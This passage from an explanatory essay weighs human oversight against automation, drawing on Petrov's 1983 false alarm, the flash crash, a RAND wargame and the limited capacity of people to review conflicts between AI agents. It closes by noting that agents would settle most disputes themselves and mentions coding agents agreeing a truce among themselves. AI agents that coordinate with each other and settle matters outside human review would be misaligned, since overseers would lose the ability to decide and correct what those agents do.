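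People can stop a mistake that a machine would have acted on. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming US nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that someone in his position might be less sceptical of a more impressive system. During the flash crash, some firms switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because trading volume had risen almost tenfold.

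Waiting for people to decide can also put the careful side at a disadvantage. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States relied mainly on human decisions and sent mostly machines into danger. RAND considered this combination the least likely to escalate, but it let China take the initiative.

People can also handle only a limited number of cases. If every accident between the two fast players led to a call for help, a person would get two calls a second. Someone who needed ten minutes for each could deal with only one in 1,200, so the agents would have to settle the rest themselves. They would also need to stop doing damage, as many of the coding agents did when they agreed a truce, so that the person could decide the dispute without first having to stop the fight.
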